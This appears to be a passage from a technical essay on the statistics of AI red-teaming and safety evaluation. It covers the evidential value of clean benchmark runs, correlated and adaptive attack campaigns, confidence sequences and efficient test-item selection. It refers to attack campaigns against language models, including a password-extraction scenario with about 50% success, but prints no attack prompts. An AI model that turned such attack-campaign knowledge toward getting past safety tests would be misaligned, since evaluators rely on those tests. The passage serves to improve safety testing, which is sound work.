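Kaur uses a similar calculation to measure what a clean result is worth. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a test finds harm if the model is unsafe, and $q_0$ the chance if its risk is acceptable. After n independent clean tests, the odds that the model is acceptable increase by a factor of

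$$\left(\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}\right)^n$$

Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. If a model gives no harmful answers on 520 prompts, the size of the standard test set AdvBench, the odds that it is the acceptable one rise by a factor of about 14. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 1.3, and the unsafe model would pass 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks can provide good evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones.

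Comparing two models takes far more data than testing one. A model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a harmful response. Detecting that a second model has half that rate, with 80% power, takes about 3,700 prompts per model.

Kaur also argues that at a 1% harm rate, a clean benchmark is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The arithmetic is correct, but both results favour the acceptable model, because in 520 prompts the unsafe model would fail about five times on average and the acceptable one between two and three times. The comparison doesn't mean that a clean result could outweigh proof that a dangerous failure is possible.

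The formula also explains the earlier warning about attacks that succeed on nearly everything. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are equal, the factor is 1, no matter how high the success rate is or how many times testers repeat the campaign. To estimate $q_1$, testers need a model they know is unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate.

### Counting campaigns instead of attempts

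Kaur's calculation depends on the tests being independent. Even on a fixed benchmark, prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. A model with a 1% harm rate would then pass about 21% of the time instead of 0.5%.

The problem is worse in an adaptive campaign, where each attempt depends on the last. Suppose a campaign of 100 attempts breaks an unsafe model 60% of the time and never breaks a safe one. A campaign with no successful attacks then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 1/0.4, or 2.5. But if testers treated the attempts as independent, each with a 5% chance of breaking an unsafe model, they would calculate a factor of 169. That factor is too high because repeated failures suggest that the attacker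 is using an approach that doesn't work, which makes another failure more likely even if the model is unsafe.

This is consistent with the earlier result that adaptive attacks do no harm. Testers can reject the claim that every attempt has *at most* a 5% chance of success without assuming anything about the attacker's skill. But to conclude from failed attempts that a model is safe, they have to assume that every attempt would have had *at least* some chance against an unsafe model, and a poor attack may have none.

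Kaur's solution is to count the whole campaign as one trial. Experiments by Jain and colleagues support this. Attackers often succeeded when they could read the model's earlier replies and always failed when they couldn't. The number of rounds is therefore a poor predictor of whether a campaign will find a weakness.

Their password scenario illustrates the correct calculation. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in half of the new runs, so $q_1$ for this weakness is about 50%. If a developer repaired the model and the repair was perfect, each clean run would double the odds that it had worked, and five would multiply them by 32. Counting all 75 rounds as separate trials, each with the same 50% chance of success, would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Even the five runs would have to start afresh, and they might not be fully independent if the same attacking model had the same blind spots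 each time.

### Confidence sequences for average rates

Testers who want to estimate an average rate and be able to stop at any time can use a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. To construct it, testers run an e-process against each possible value of the average and keep the values against which the evidence has never reached 20.

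Testers who want the freedom to stop early need more attempts to reach the same precision. The table shows roughly how many independent attempts they need to estimate a success rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points. The middle rows use Pocock's thresholds, and the last uses the e-process from *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, tuned to be most precise at that sample size.

| When testers may look at the results | Attempts needed |
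|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 250 |
| At 5 planned checks | 370 |
| At 10 planned checks | 420 |
| At any time | 590 |

Checking at any time therefore takes about 2.4 times as many attempts as a single analysis. A team that can commit to five or ten checks gets most of the flexibility with far fewer attempts.

Recent methods choose more informative test items to reduce the number of evaluations needed. *CELEUS* (2026) combines low-compute predictions for every item with actual results on selected items, and corrects for the selection by inverse-probability weighting. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated items than competing methods. But it assumes that each item has one fixed result, whereas a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

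The saving also applies mainly to the average over a fixed pool of items. To extend the result to similar items outside the pool, *CELEUS* widens the interval by an amount that shrinks as the pool grows. If half of the 5% error allowance goes to this step, the interval grows by about 15 percentage points on each side for a pool of 100 objectives, and by 1.5 points for a pool of 10,000. Red-team campaigns with only a hundred objectives would therefore gain little from the saving.

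In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) used the records of earlier models to decide which questions to ask a new one, but uniform sampling sometimes did better than their adaptive rules. One reason is that rarely selected questions carry large weights, so the test's bets must be smaller to avoid losing everything on one result.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, which is closer to what a developer needs when deciding whether to stop testing. This chance can only fall as testers discover more failures, and the method gives an upper limit on it that stays valid whenever testing stops.

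A test of the method used records of coding agents and stopped once the limit fell below 10%. With accurate labels for every session, this took 3,045 sessions on average. When an automatic judge did most of the labelling and accurate labels corrected its mistakes, the number of accurate labels fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. The better choice depends on the relative cost of sessions and accurate labels.

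This method lets testers choose tasks adaptively, but like other uses of inverse-probability weighting, it requires known probabilities, in this case the probability that each task is chosen in testing and the probability that it arises in real use. A red team that invents new attacks usually can't provide these, but it can still use an e-process to reject a claim that every attack is unlikely to work.
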